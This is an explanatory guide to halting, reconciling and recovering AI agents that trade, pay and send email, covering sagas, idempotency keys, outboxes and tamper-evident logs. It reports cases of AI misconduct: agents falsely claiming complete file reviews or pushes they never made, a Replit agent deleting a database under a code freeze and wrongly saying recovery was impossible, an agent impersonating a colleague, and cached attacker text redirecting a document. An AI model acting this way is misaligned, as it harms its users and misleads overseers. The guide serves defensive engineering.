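Suppose the drop copy takes a second to arrive and the broker refreshes its positions every five minutes. If the last change came at 10:02, the program can finish a little after 10:07, and any new message before then restarts the wait. Custody records arrive too late for this test, so a reasonable compromise is to treat the result as provisional, let a person act on it, and confirm it against the next day's statement. The example fails the second condition until someone finds out what happened to the payment.

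The quiet period is the weakest of the four conditions, because it is reliable evidence only if every report arrives within some maximum delay. According to CME Group's *EBS Market and eFix DR for Drop Copy*, if a disaster forces two of its currency-trading platforms to move to a backup site, CME removes every open order but sends no drop copy messages, and customers have to clear the orders from their own systems. CME's futures market used to cancel long-lasting orders in the same situation, but CME Group (2025) announced that they would stay open after the move. A program that applied either rule to the wrong market would get its list of working orders wrong and receive no message to correct it. So after the quiet period, the program should request the full list of orders and positions once more.

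Chandy and Lamport call termination a stable property, meaning that once it becomes true, it stays true. If a consistent snapshot shows that all activity has ended, then it has, but a snapshot that shows activity proves only that the activity hadn't ended when the snapshot began. A failed completion test is therefore a reason to run the test again, and only repeated failure is a reason for alarm. Termination is less reliably stable in an account than in a computer program, though, because a stop-loss order left in place or an expiring option can restart activity.

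### When it can't finish

The broker may be offline, or may keep reporting a figure that nobody can trace. The owner should set a deadline for reconciliation in advance, after which a person takes over and the agent stays halted. RTS 6 requires firms to plan alternative arrangements for managing their outstanding orders and positions. An owner outside its scope needs such a plan too, even if it is only a phone number and a printed list of accounts.

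The person taking over can still act before the true position is known. Suppose the broker shows 550 shares of X but can produce reports for only 400. The account holds either 400 or 550 shares, so selling up to 400 can't leave it short. To hedge, the person can calculate the exposure under both counts and choose a trade that is tolerable either way.

FIA notes that exchanges review trades at clearly wrong prices only if the affected party reports them within a set window. The owner should therefore report a suspicious trade before finishing the investigation. The message to the broker should also mention any orders that may still be in the market.

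The worst response is to add a balancing entry, a made-up correction of 150 shares that makes the two records agree. This removes the evidence that something is wrong, so the next comparison will pass.

### What the agent still remembers

Correcting the ledger leaves the agent's plan and notes unchanged, so the plan may still have a target of 1,000 X, and the notes may still contain "order B has not filled".

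*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes records and checks for every point where agent software moves information between four stores: the text the model is working with, the full session history, the memory that lasts between sessions, and the outside environment. A transfer can let in unchecked content, lose information when rewriting it, or restore an earlier state incompletely. Incomplete restoration matters most after a halt, because somebody may reset the agent's files without resetting its memory.

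Shah and Kathrotia tested their approach on 120 sequences with planted faults and 120 without. Using a record of every transfer, they detected 98.3% of the faulty sequences with no false alarms, compared with 16.7% using an ordinary log of tool calls. The 98.3% figure probably overstates how well the method works, because they designed the records with these kinds of faults in mind. The 16.7% figure is more useful to an owner, since most people would look at a tool log.

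Restoring a saved checkpoint doesn't solve the problem either, because it doesn't undo what the agent has already done in outside systems. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains why the timing of the save can't fix this, using the example of an agent that makes a payment and records its progress. If the agent pays first and a rollback returns it to a point before the record, it may pay twice. If it records first and fails before paying, it may skip the payment. A later survey, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), compares several recovery systems and finds that none removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached outside services.

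### Deleted text that still affects decisions

The least visible leftover is the model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from text the model has read so that it doesn't have to process that text again for each new word. Some applications keep this cache between turns to save time. If someone deletes part of the conversation but the application keeps the cache, the model can still use the deleted part.

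Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which work that had been rejected and deleted still changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave an agent a sensitive document to deliver to an approved recipient. The agent explored a line of work containing an attacker's address. The application then rejected that work and deleted it from the conversation. In the 25 cases, the agent sent the document to the attacker even though the address appeared nowhere in the text that the application supplied for the decision.

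The 63 cases come from seven openly available models, each tested with three ways of introducing the address and three strengths of wording. Two models failed in all nine of their cases, one failed in six, one failed in a single case, and three never failed. Naming a recipient, without any instruction, was enough to cause 7 of the 25 failures.

To confirm the cause, Zhang and Yang gave the model the same new text with a rebuilt cache, and all 63 cases were safe. They also replaced only the attacker's address in the cached text with neutral words of the same length, which eliminated all 25 failures. So the deleted content caused the failures, not a side effect of a longer cache.

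The 40% failure rate is a poor guide to how often this happens in practice, because the researchers built every case to expose the problem. The models are also small by current standards, with up to 36 billion parameters. The fault affects only applications that keep one session's cache after deleting part of its text. A common alternative avoids the problem by reusing cached results only when the same text appears in the new request. Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown.

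The two remedies that a developer would probably try first didn't solve the problem. LangGraph's official rollback feature correctly removed the rejected work from the conversation, but the agent still failed in 25 of 45 cases across five models. Telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced that to 14 of 45, but made no difference for one of the models. Rebuilding the cache from the remaining text worked, as did cutting it back to the point before the rejected work or restoring a copy saved at that point. The researchers estimate that a rebuild takes at least 1.6 seconds for a very long conversation, which is a minor delay after a halt.

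Similarly, the trading agent's rejected plan to buy another 500 X could survive in the cache and influence its first decision after a restart. The owner can avoid this by handling each kind of leftover state separately.

| State | What may be wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | It aims for positions chosen before the halt | Discard it and plan again from the reconciled account |
| Lasting memory | Notes about fills, prices or permissions are out of date | Review everything written since the last agreed position |
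| Conversation history | It contains abandoned work and may have lost its original limits | Save a copy for the investigation and start a new conversation |
| Cached computation | It may include text that someone has deleted | End the session and rebuild the cache |

If a commercial provider hides its cache, Shah and Kathrotia suggest resending the whole conversation without any stored session, or changing the start of the conversation so that no cached version matches. Sub-agents and any memory they share have to be cleaned in the same way, or the main agent can read the old note about order B back in from a sub-agent's records.

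### The agent's own account of what it did

Asking a halted agent what it was doing can be useful, because its records may be the only ones that show orders A and B were two halves of one hedge. Its answer still needs to be checked, and recent tests suggest checking it closely.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening one. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report: 52.8% claimed a complete review and 27.5% didn't mention the unopened files. Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models tested, opened every file more often than any other model, but claimed a complete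 review in 39 of the 53 runs where it hadn't.

Reviewing many files encourages skimming, so these rates may not apply to questions such as "did you place this order?" But nobody had asked the agents to hide anything, and the correct answer was in their own logs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Agents sometimes misreport their actions too. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported "Pushed changes to remote" when its log contained no such command. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which an agent uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but had put them in a different copy of the project from the one its user was waiting for. The trading equivalent is a real fill in the wrong account,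 which a check that looked only for evidence of a trade would miss.

The person handling the halt can use the agent's summary as a list of leads. If the summary mentions a purchase that appears in no outside record, someone should check whether the gate's log missed an order. If an outside record contradicts the summary, the record takes precedence. Claims that nobody can confirm should stay out of the restarted agent's memory, where the next session could treat them as fact.

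## Payments, emails and other half-finished actions

The $5,000 payment in the worked example still has no known outcome. Agents that send emails, edit databases or release software also leave actions whose outcomes are unknown. The halt follows the same steps for these agents, but few of the services they use confirm a cancellation as clearly as a market does. The halt program should handle each action according to whether anyone can still undo it.

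### Four kinds of action

| The action can be... | Example | What the halt does |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | An email waiting in a queue | Removes it from the queue |
| Reversed | A changed database row whose old value is on file | Leaves it until a person approves putting the old value back |
| Offset | A card payment | Finds out whether it went through, then leaves any refund to a person |
| Not undone | An email that someone has read | Limits the consequences, for example by changing a password the email revealed |

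The same action can move from one kind to another, depending on timing and preparation. If the gate holds outgoing emails for five minutes, a halt can withhold an email at minute four but not at minute six. Deleting a table of customer records is reversible only if there is a recent backup. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible actions before switching on a new version of an agent, and putting stricter controls on them. For an email agent, that could mean requiring approval for any message to someone outside the company.

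Even an easily reversible change can persist if nobody knows about it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the administrator account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Changing the name back would take seconds, but someone who halted the agent while it was waiting might think it had done nothing unless they checked the gate's log, which would show the change.

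### Holding effects in an outbox

An outbox increases the number of actions that a halt can withhold. When the agent tries to send an email, the gate stores the request, and a separate program sends the email after a delay or once somebody approves it. Until then, a halt can cancel the email without contacting anyone.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an outbox for AI agents. Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results the content came from, any approval's status, an idempotency key and whether the system has sent the action. Waiting and cancelled entries keep their status after a crash. The system resends an action only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete.

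Keeping entries waiting is sensible after a crash but risky after a halt, because restarting the agent on Monday could release the emails it wrote on Friday. The halt should cancel waiting entries, and the sending program should check each entry's permission number just before releasing it.

An outbox delays everything that passes through it, including emails whose replies the agent needs. The delay matters little for invoices and announcements, but an outbox would be a poor way to handle share orders, whose prices could be out of date after five minutes.

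### Sagas: undoing a task step by step

When a task consists of several actions, a database normally hides the changes until the whole task succeeds, but doing this for hours can block everyone else who needs the same data. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long task into short steps that take effect immediately and pairs each step with a compensating step that offsets it.

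Suppose an agent handles an order for a $1,000 laptop:

| Step | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| 1. Reserve a laptop in the warehouse | Release the reservation |
| 2. Charge the customer | Refund the charge |
| 3. Book a courier | Cancel the booking |
| 4. Email a confirmation | Email a correction |

If the courier booking fails, the saga refunds the customer and then releases the laptop. In general, writing T for a step and C for its compensation, a saga with n steps should end in one of two ways:

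**T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ** or **T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁**

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps rely on earlier ones. If the saga released the laptop first and the refund then failed, the shop could sell the laptop to someone else while still holding the first customer's money.

A halt can arrive between any two steps or in the middle of one. The halt program must first check whether the current step took effect, because otherwise it might refund a charge that never went through. A person can then choose to undo the completed steps or finish the remaining ones. If only the confirmation email is missing, sending it is better than cancelling the whole order. Compensating steps, such as refunds, count as new actions, so the gate blocks them until someone authorises them.

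Sagas fail in three main ways.

**The compensation fails.** The bank may reject a refund because the customer has closed the account. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, lists a fault during compensation as a separate category but doesn't test it. The halt program should treat a compensation like any other action by giving it an idempotency key, confirming its outcome, and calling a person if it fails.

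**Someone has already acted on the result.** Suppose the agent wrongly changes a customer's address from A to B, and an employee corrects it to C. If the halt program then restores A, it wipes out the correction. It should restore the old value only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote. This check doesn't help if the warehouse has already shipped a parcel to B.

**No compensation exists.** A correction doesn't make anyone forget the first email, so steps like this should come after everything that might fail. Physical harm is a more serious case, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that injures someone through a robot. The paper supports building standard ways to undo agents' actions, partly to protect the users of hijacked agents. It warns, however, that reviewing undo requests could take a lot of labour and that whoever runs the undo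 service would bear the cost of poor oversight.

### When a retry is safe

If a payment request gets no reply, resending it is safe only if there is evidence that the first payment hasn't gone through and never will, or if the receiver will recognise the second request as a repeat. The sender can make repeats recognisable by attaching a unique label, called an idempotency key, to the request. A receiver that gets the same key again returns the original result instead of paying twice. Some payment companies, such as Stripe, also reject a repeated key if the amount or another detail has changed.

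Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking whether a payment exists can't always replace a key. Suppose a request without a key gets no reply. It may have been lost, or it may be stuck in a queue that will deliver it in ten minutes. Until then, every check will find no payment in either case. A procedure that checks after two minutes and resends if it finds no payment will therefore resend in both cases, and if the first request was only delayed, the recipient gets paid twice. Waiting before the check solves the problem only if the maximum delay is known, and few services publish it.

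Li then tested nine models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment, with instructions to perform every action exactly once. When an action had gone through but the reply was lost, six of the strongest models duplicated it in only 0.5% of cases, because they checked before retrying. They duplicated it in 56% of cases when the first request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice. Double delivery produces no error that would prompt a check, so only a key on the first request can help.

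When every service accepted keys, duplicates across four of the models fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had either left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the second, for example by adding "-retry1". When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking gave the right result in 84% of cases and took 50 minutes on average. Keys attached automatically by a program gave the right result in 94% of cases and took a minute and a half.

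An unreliable way to check whether an action went through can be worse than none. When an action had no idempotency key but agents could check its status, they duplicated it about 30% of the time, compared with 13% when they couldn't check at all. In those cases, they usually asked a person.

Sah and colleagues got much worse results for lost replies. In their tests, simple retrying duplicated the action in 53% of trials with two small open models, and in 58% with two newer commercial ones. This is probably mainly because their software automatically repeated any failed call up to three times before the model could check anything. Li also found that automatic retries cut the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%.

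In Sah and colleagues' tests, idempotency keys did little when the receiving service ignored them. When keys were attached but only some services honoured them, the commercial models recovered from faults in 33% of the tasks they could complete when nothing failed. When the researchers made every service honour the keys, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared.

All these services were simulated, and real ones may discard a key after a while. If a provider keeps keys for a day and a halt lasts a weekend, resending Friday's payment on Monday could pay the recipient twice. A model may also word its request slightly differently the second time, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes, so a key calculated from the text may not match. The gate should create one key for each intended payment and store it before sending anything.

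A key also protects only one request, but releasing software usually takes several. One common method is to start the new version beside the old one and then switch users over. If the agent stops between these two steps, both versions are running and the old one still serves users, which is tolerable.

Other changes can be harder to recover from when they stop partway. Sah and colleagues interrupted four kinds of multi-step change: a software deployment, a database restructuring, a file upload and a change to stored code. Retrying never succeeded, with or without keys. Checking first let the agent complete the deployment every time, because it could see that the new version already existed and go on to the switch. Checking never worked for the other three. The code change, for instance, had left a lock file that blocked every further attempt. A halt program therefore needs specific repair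 steps for each kind of change, as well as permission to look at what happened.

### The $5,000 payment

The gate's log contains the payment's idempotency key, recipient and amount. The halt program uses the key to look up the payment's status with the payment provider, and this lookup moves no money.

| Provider's answer | If the owner wants the payment | If the owner doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
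| Never received | Resend it with the same key and details | Keep it blocked and ask the provider to refuse it if it arrives |
| Pending | Wait and ask again | Request cancellation, then wait for a final answer |
| Completed | Record it | Ask for a refund |

"Never received" is the most misleading of these answers because the request may still be in transit. Resending it with the same idempotency key is safe while the provider still stores that key, because the provider will treat whichever copy arrives second as a duplicate.

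If the owner no longer wants the payment and the provider can't block it, the owner may be able to stop it by using the same key for a one-cent payment between their own accounts. A provider that rejects a repeated key with different details would then refuse the $5,000 request when it arrived. This resembles replacing a pending blockchain transaction, and fails in the same way if the original arrives first. It is an unusual use of a key, so the owner should ask the provider before relying on it.

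The halt program should also search for other payments of $5,000 to the same recipient. If the sub-agent sent the payment too, it probably used a different key, so a query for the first key wouldn't find that payment.

While the payment is pending, the owner should treat the $5,000 as spent and not count on it to meet a margin call. A cancellation request can arrive too late, as it can for an order. If the payment has gone through, a refund usually needs the recipient's cooperation and is a new payment, with its own key, that can also fail. If the provider reports that the payment failed, that result is also final, and the owner decides whether to try again.

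In the example, the provider first reports the payment as "pending" and ten minutes later as "completed". The account's cash has fallen by $22,500, which matches the combined total of the share trades and the payment. The invoice was genuine, so the owner lets the payment stand. No outcomes are still unknown, so the halt program can finish the reconciliation.

If the provider hadn't answered at all, the payment would have stayed "unknown" until someone reached the provider by phone.

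### Recovery systems built for agents

Few agent systems have a built-in way to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. The table compares three designs from 2026.

| Design | How it handles effects | What the researchers measured | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | Holds them until the whole task passes a check | Stopped 45 of 45 harmful tasks | Rules that recognise the harm, and tools that go through it |
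| Planarian | Lets them happen and records how to offset them | Added 1–3% to task time | Compensations that exist and work |
| Tallam's five-plane architecture | Can order a rollback as one of six responses | Speed and correctness of its decision-making core | An inverse action being available |

Cordon makes local changes in a private copy of the files and puts outside effects in its outbox. It then checks the task as a whole, which can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single step. For example, an agent investigating an outage might leak a password by reading a log that contains it, summarising the log and posting the summary to a company chat, even though each step looks routine.

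Chen and colleagues ran 45 such tasks on a commercial agent. Without protection, the agent took the harmful action every time. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 cases, missed 26 and noticed five too late. Cordon had a perfect score, but this is less impressive because the researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk it was designed to catch. The rollback result is more relevant to a halt. Cordon discarded a failed step's local changes in about 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue correctly in all 15 trials. When people approved every held action, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26. Neither rollback nor approval helps once an effect has left the outbox.

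*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach for outside services. Before the agent changes a database, Planarian saves the affected rows, and afterwards it records which rows changed. The database performs the save, the change and the record together or not at all. To roll back, Planarian applies the saved values in reverse order, then restores the agent's files and running programs from a snapshot. It blocks any action it has no method for offsetting.

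This refusal is a strong safeguard, but it also limits where the system can be used. Guo and colleagues built the outside part only for SQL databases, the most common type, so an agent that sends emails or payments would need a new component for each service. They also assume that nobody else changes the data the agent uses, which is rarely true of a company's main database. A rollback waits for running calls to finish, so a call that never returns could hold it up. The 1–3% figure measures speed, and Guo and colleagues don't report how often a rollback restored the right data in their tests.

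Tallam's design includes rollback alongside responses such as pausing the agent or asking a person. Rollback runs an inverse action where one exists, so it has the same limits as a saga. The design's tests didn't include a complete system with a live agent, so there is no evidence yet of how well rollback works.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares Cordon and Planarian with several other systems, including ACRFence, which logs irreversible effects. If a restored agent repeats a request, ACRFence can return the recorded result instead of performing the action again. This works only if someone has correctly labelled the action as irreversible.

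An owner could combine the designs by using an outbox for emails and payments that can wait, saved row values for a database that only the agent changes, and approval for anything else.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that an AI agent from Replit, an online service for building software, had deleted his application's live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to touch anything. After the deletion, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back, according to Vanlightly, whose account relies on Lemkin's own posts.

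A stop button would probably not have saved the database, because an agent can delete one with a single command that finishes before anyone can react. Cancellation wouldn't have helped either, since no action was still pending.

Suspending the agent beforehand would have prevented the deletion. The freeze was only a written instruction, like the one Yue gave her email agent. A gate setting that refused every change to the live database would have enforced the freeze. Even without a freeze, a rule that held all large deletions for approval would also have prevented this one.

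Suspending the agent after the deletion would still have been worthwhile, to keep it from attempting its own repairs. Reconciliation would have corrected its false claim, because someone following the procedure would have checked the database service for saved versions instead of relying on the agent's answer.

The data could be recovered only because a version had been saved before the accident. A restored database lacks anything written after that version, so customers' latest changes may need to be re-entered by hand. Restoring it also cannot recall emails that the application sent in the meantime. Owners can reduce these losses by saving versions often and by hiding deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. The agent's credentials should not allow it to delete the backups or shorten that period.

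## What to log before, during and after a halt

The halt program uses the gate's log to find which orders, emails or payments an agent has sent since a backup was made. The backup can restore a database, but it doesn't show those actions. The log has to be complete at every moment because nobody knows when a halt will come.

### Recording an action before taking it

Databases solve a similar problem with write-ahead logging. Before a database changes its data, it writes the change to a log on disk, and after a crash it uses the log to finish or undo whatever it had started. A gate can do much the same for an agent by logging each intended action, such as "buy 500 X at $50", before sending the order, then adding the outcome once it has one. An entry without an outcome marks an in-flight action.

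Order C in the worked example had no acknowledgement at the halt. The table shows what the halt program would find under two ways of logging.

| What happened to order C | Log written only after a reply | Write-ahead log |
|---|---|---|
| Never left the gate | Nothing | Intention, no outcome |
| Still in transit | Nothing | Intention, no outcome |
| Reached the market, but the reply got lost | Nothing | Intention, no outcome |
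| Reached the market, and the reply arrived | Order and reply | Intention and reply |

The write-ahead log can't distinguish between the first three cases, but it lists C, so the halt program would query the broker about it. With the other kind of log, the program would cancel A and B and might then treat the job as complete. C could then arrive and buy $25,000 of X. Reconciliation would find the extra 500 shares, but with no logged order to explain them, they would look like a purchase by a thief or a rogue sub-agent.

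If the gate crashes after logging the intention to send an order but before sending it, the log will contain an order that was never sent. Checking that entry takes one unnecessary query, which is much better than missing a real order.

The intention has to include the order's identifier, which the halt program uses to request the order's status. The intention also has to be on disk before the order is sent. Operating systems often keep new data in memory for a few seconds before saving it, and a power cut in that time would erase the entry, so the gate has to force each entry to disk, even though this causes a short delay. Only a final state, such as a confirmed cancellation, should count as an outcome.

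### The halt record

The halt itself needs a record too, since the person who investigates it may not have been there.

| Field | Why someone will need it |
|---|---|
| Who or what triggered the halt, and why | To judge whether it was a false halt |
| The time of each step | To find where the delay was |
| The orders and tools affected | To check that nothing escaped |
| Every cancel request and reply | To settle a dispute with the broker |
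| Positions before and after | To work out what the halt cost |
| Breaks and their explanations | To spot a fault that keeps coming back |
| Human decisions | To know who decided what, and on which figures |
| Versions of the model and software | To reproduce the fault |

Here is a record for the worked example, with an invented trigger, times and version numbers. The halt comes at 10:02 in New York, or 15:02 UTC.

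```
HALT 31       Times in UTC, from the gate's clock
Trigger       Automatic check: price of Y 12 s old, limit 10 s
Covers        Main agent, sub-agent; order and payment tools
Versions      Model release 6.2-1104, harness 4.2.1, gate 1.9,
              agent's instructions v88
Before        Agent's records: 400 X, 0 Y

15:02:00.000  Gate set to cancel-only, counter raised from 7 to 8,
              agents' credentials revoked
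15:02:00.002  A, B, C: cancel requests sent
15:02:00.008  A: 100 filled
15:02:00.010  C: "unknown order"; C marked unknown
15:02:00.011  A: request acknowledged, pending cancel
15:02:00.013  A: 50 filled
15:02:00.016  A: cancelled, 550 filled in total
15:02:00.030  C: second cancel request sent
15:02:00.040  C: cancelled, 0 filled
15:02:01.002  B: no reply; status requested
15:02:01.015  B: cancelled, 500 filled in total
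15:02:01.016  Gate closed
15:02:05      Payment of $5,000: pending
15:03:10      Breaks: 150 X (two late fills), 500 Y (one late fill)
15:12:05      Payment of $5,000: completed
15:17:10      Reconciled: 550 X, -500 Y, cash down $22,500
15:20:00      Owner: payment stands; hold position until a
              colleague reviews it at 17:00. Typical daily gain
              or loss $379, tolerable loss $1,000
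```

The last entry records a decision to do nothing and the figures it was based on. If X falls sharply at 16:00, the decision will look careless to anyone who doesn't know what the owner knew at 15:20.

The version field should contain more than the model's name, because a provider can update a model without changing its name. The log should also record the version on each machine separately, because a single version number for Knight's router would have hidden the old code on its eighth server.

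The record should stay open for at least another day, until the custody statement confirms the position. If the market corrects a fill overnight, someone should add a new entry and leave the old one in place, since the owner made decisions based on it.

### Putting events in order

The times in the sample record all come from one clock. The broker's and market's records use other clocks, so an investigator who merges all the records by time can get events in the wrong order. Suppose an order reached the market 10 milliseconds before the halt, but the market's clock is 30 milliseconds ahead of the gate's. The merged record shows the order arriving 20 milliseconds after the halt, and the investigator may look for a fault in the gate that doesn't exist.

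Sequence numbers give the order of events on a single machine or connection even when the clocks are wrong, because message 214 always comes before message 216. To order events on different machines, an investigator can use the fact that a message must be sent before it is received. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport turned this into a method in 1978. Each machine keeps a counter, raises it by one for every event, and attaches it to every message. A machine that receives a message sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own value and the message's. If one event could have caused another, it always has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't show that an event could have caused a later-numbered one, because unrelated events on different machines can also have different numbers.

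The gate, the agents and the halt program can all use such counters. A broker won't, but its replies contain the order identifier, which links each reply to a request. Each linked pair also gives an estimate of how far apart the gate's and broker's clocks are. If the gate sends a query at 0 milliseconds and receives the answer at 20, the broker must have written the answer in between. If the broker's time stamp reads 45, its clock is between 25 and 45 milliseconds ahead. This difference is worth measuring and recording at every halt.

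The order records in RTS 6 use UTC, which avoids the hour that local clocks repeat every autumn. For clock accuracy, they refer to a separate regulation, 2017/574. As adopted in 2016, that regulation allowed clocks to differ from UTC by up to 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading and one millisecond for most other automated trading. Two clocks that are each within a millisecond of UTC can be two milliseconds apart, enough time for about three executions at Knight's rate. An ordinary computer clock that synchronises over the internet is accurate enough for an agent that trades every five seconds.

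### Keeping the log safe from the agent

An agent with access to its own log can damage it without meaning to deceive anyone. For example, it might delete old log files to free disk space. The gate should therefore write the log, using credentials the agent doesn't have, to storage where entries can be added but not changed or deleted.

The log also has to be stored on a different machine from the agent. Many agents run in temporary containers, isolated environments whose files disappear when the container shuts down, so a halt could erase the only record of what it interrupted. Entries should be copied there as soon as the gate writes them, because copying every ten minutes would miss the last few minutes before the halt, which matter most.

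If the log storage fails or fills up, the gate should still pass cancellations but refuse new orders, because there would be no record of them afterwards. The halt program can keep the log entries for cancellations in memory and save them later.

Restricting access doesn't protect the log from the people who administer it. A firm that has lost money may be tempted to tidy up the record, and chained hashes make that detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code under a good modern function. Each log entry gets a hash calculated from its own text joined to the previous entry's hash:

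**hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, entryₙ)**

If someone changes "550 filled" to "400 filled" in a log entry, the entry no longer matches its hash, and correcting that hash makes the next entry's hash wrong. Anyone with a copy of the log can check the whole chain of hashes in seconds.

Someone who controls the entire log can still change an entry and recalculate every hash after it, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that passes the check. The gate can limit this by sending its latest hash every minute to someone outside the firm, such as an auditor. A forger can then alter, without detection, only the entries written since the last hash was sent. The halt program should also send a hash as soon as the halt begins and when it ends.

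A valid chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. The gate could still have recorded something false, or an action could have bypassed the gate, and only a comparison with outside records would reveal either problem.

### Stopping first and saving evidence second

When a halt begins, some evidence exists only in the agent's working memory, such as unsent requests or the latest part of its conversation with the model, and ending the process destroys it. Copying the memory first might take a minute. In that time, an agent that trades every five seconds would make 12 more trades, and one trading at Knight's rate would make almost 89,000.

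The gate removes most of this conflict because, in its cancel-only setting, the agent's process can keep running for a while without being able to trade. The halt program can then freeze the process, copy its memory and end it. It should do this before anyone clears the agent's cached computation, because deleted text that remains in the cache may have caused the fault.

If the agent has found a way around the gate, or nobody is sure whether the gate is working, someone should end the process immediately and accept the loss of evidence. The decision shouldn't be left to whoever is on duty, because they will probably be thinking about the investigation they will face afterwards.

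Cloud services and model providers often delete their logs automatically after a set period, so the halt procedure should include a request to preserve them.

### Private data in the log

A complete log of an email agent contains other people's emails, and a complete log of a coding agent may contain passwords. The more the log holds, the more damage a leak does. People may also have a legal right to have their data erased, which is hard to honor if the log doesn't allow deletions.

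One solution is to keep private content out of the chain. The gate encrypts each email with its own key and stores it separately, and the log entry contains only the email's hash. Destroying the key makes the email unreadable and leaves the chain intact. But the hash alone can reveal short content, such as a phone number, because a computer can quickly hash all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and find the match. Adding a long random number to the content before hashing it prevents this, as long as that number is destroyed along with the key.

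Passwords should never reach the log. The gate can replace each one with a label such as "broker password", which is all an investigator needs.

The law sometimes requires firms to log private data. RTS 6, for example, requires high-frequency firms to keep order records that include the client's full name and identification code, and the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision.

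### What the law requires

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must keep | How long | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6, Article 28 | High-frequency trading firms | Details of every order | Five years | 3 January 2018 |
| RTS 6, Article 5 | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Every material software change | Not stated | 3 January 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of AI for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | Automatic logs of events | At least six months | 2 December 2027 |
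| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk AI in regulated products | Automatic logs of events | At least six months | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission requires a firm to record each order "immediately after order submission" (Article 28). This is the wrong sequence for a halt, because a crash between submission and recording leaves an order with no entry. A firm should log its intention to place the order before submitting it, and treat the legal record as a second entry.

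The firm must record when each software change was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. Under Article 21, a broker that lets clients trade directly under its own trading code must record their orders, including changes and cancellations, the alerts from its monitoring, and any changes to its filters. These records cover a good part of what a halt log needs, but these articles don't require anyone to record who triggered a halt or why.

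Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Like Article 14, these articles probably don't bind a trading agent, but its owner can treat them as a guide.

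The later dates are now law under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Digital Omnibus, which is dated 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which give providers a recognised way to comply. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that two standards on logging were still drafts in June. One of them, EN 18229-1, covers how to choose which events to log, according to the German engineering association VDE. Until it is final, providers have to work out for themselves what Article 12's general wording means for an agent.

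### Reading the log in time

A log can meet all these requirements and still be useless if nobody reads it. Most agents work under no rule that sets a deadline for alerts, but trading firms do. Under RTS 6, their monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of an event, and their checks for market manipulation must normally raise one by the start of the next trading day.

On 18 July 2026, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" in the area. Anthropic had set the agent to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly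 murder* (2026), an ABC News story published by 102.5 The Bone, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The harm was small, mostly by luck. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know the tip was false until Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in their records marked as spam. If it had reached a detective, it could have taken up weeks of their time. An email to the police the next morning would have prevented that, so reading the log promptly would have been nearly as good as stopping the agent in time.

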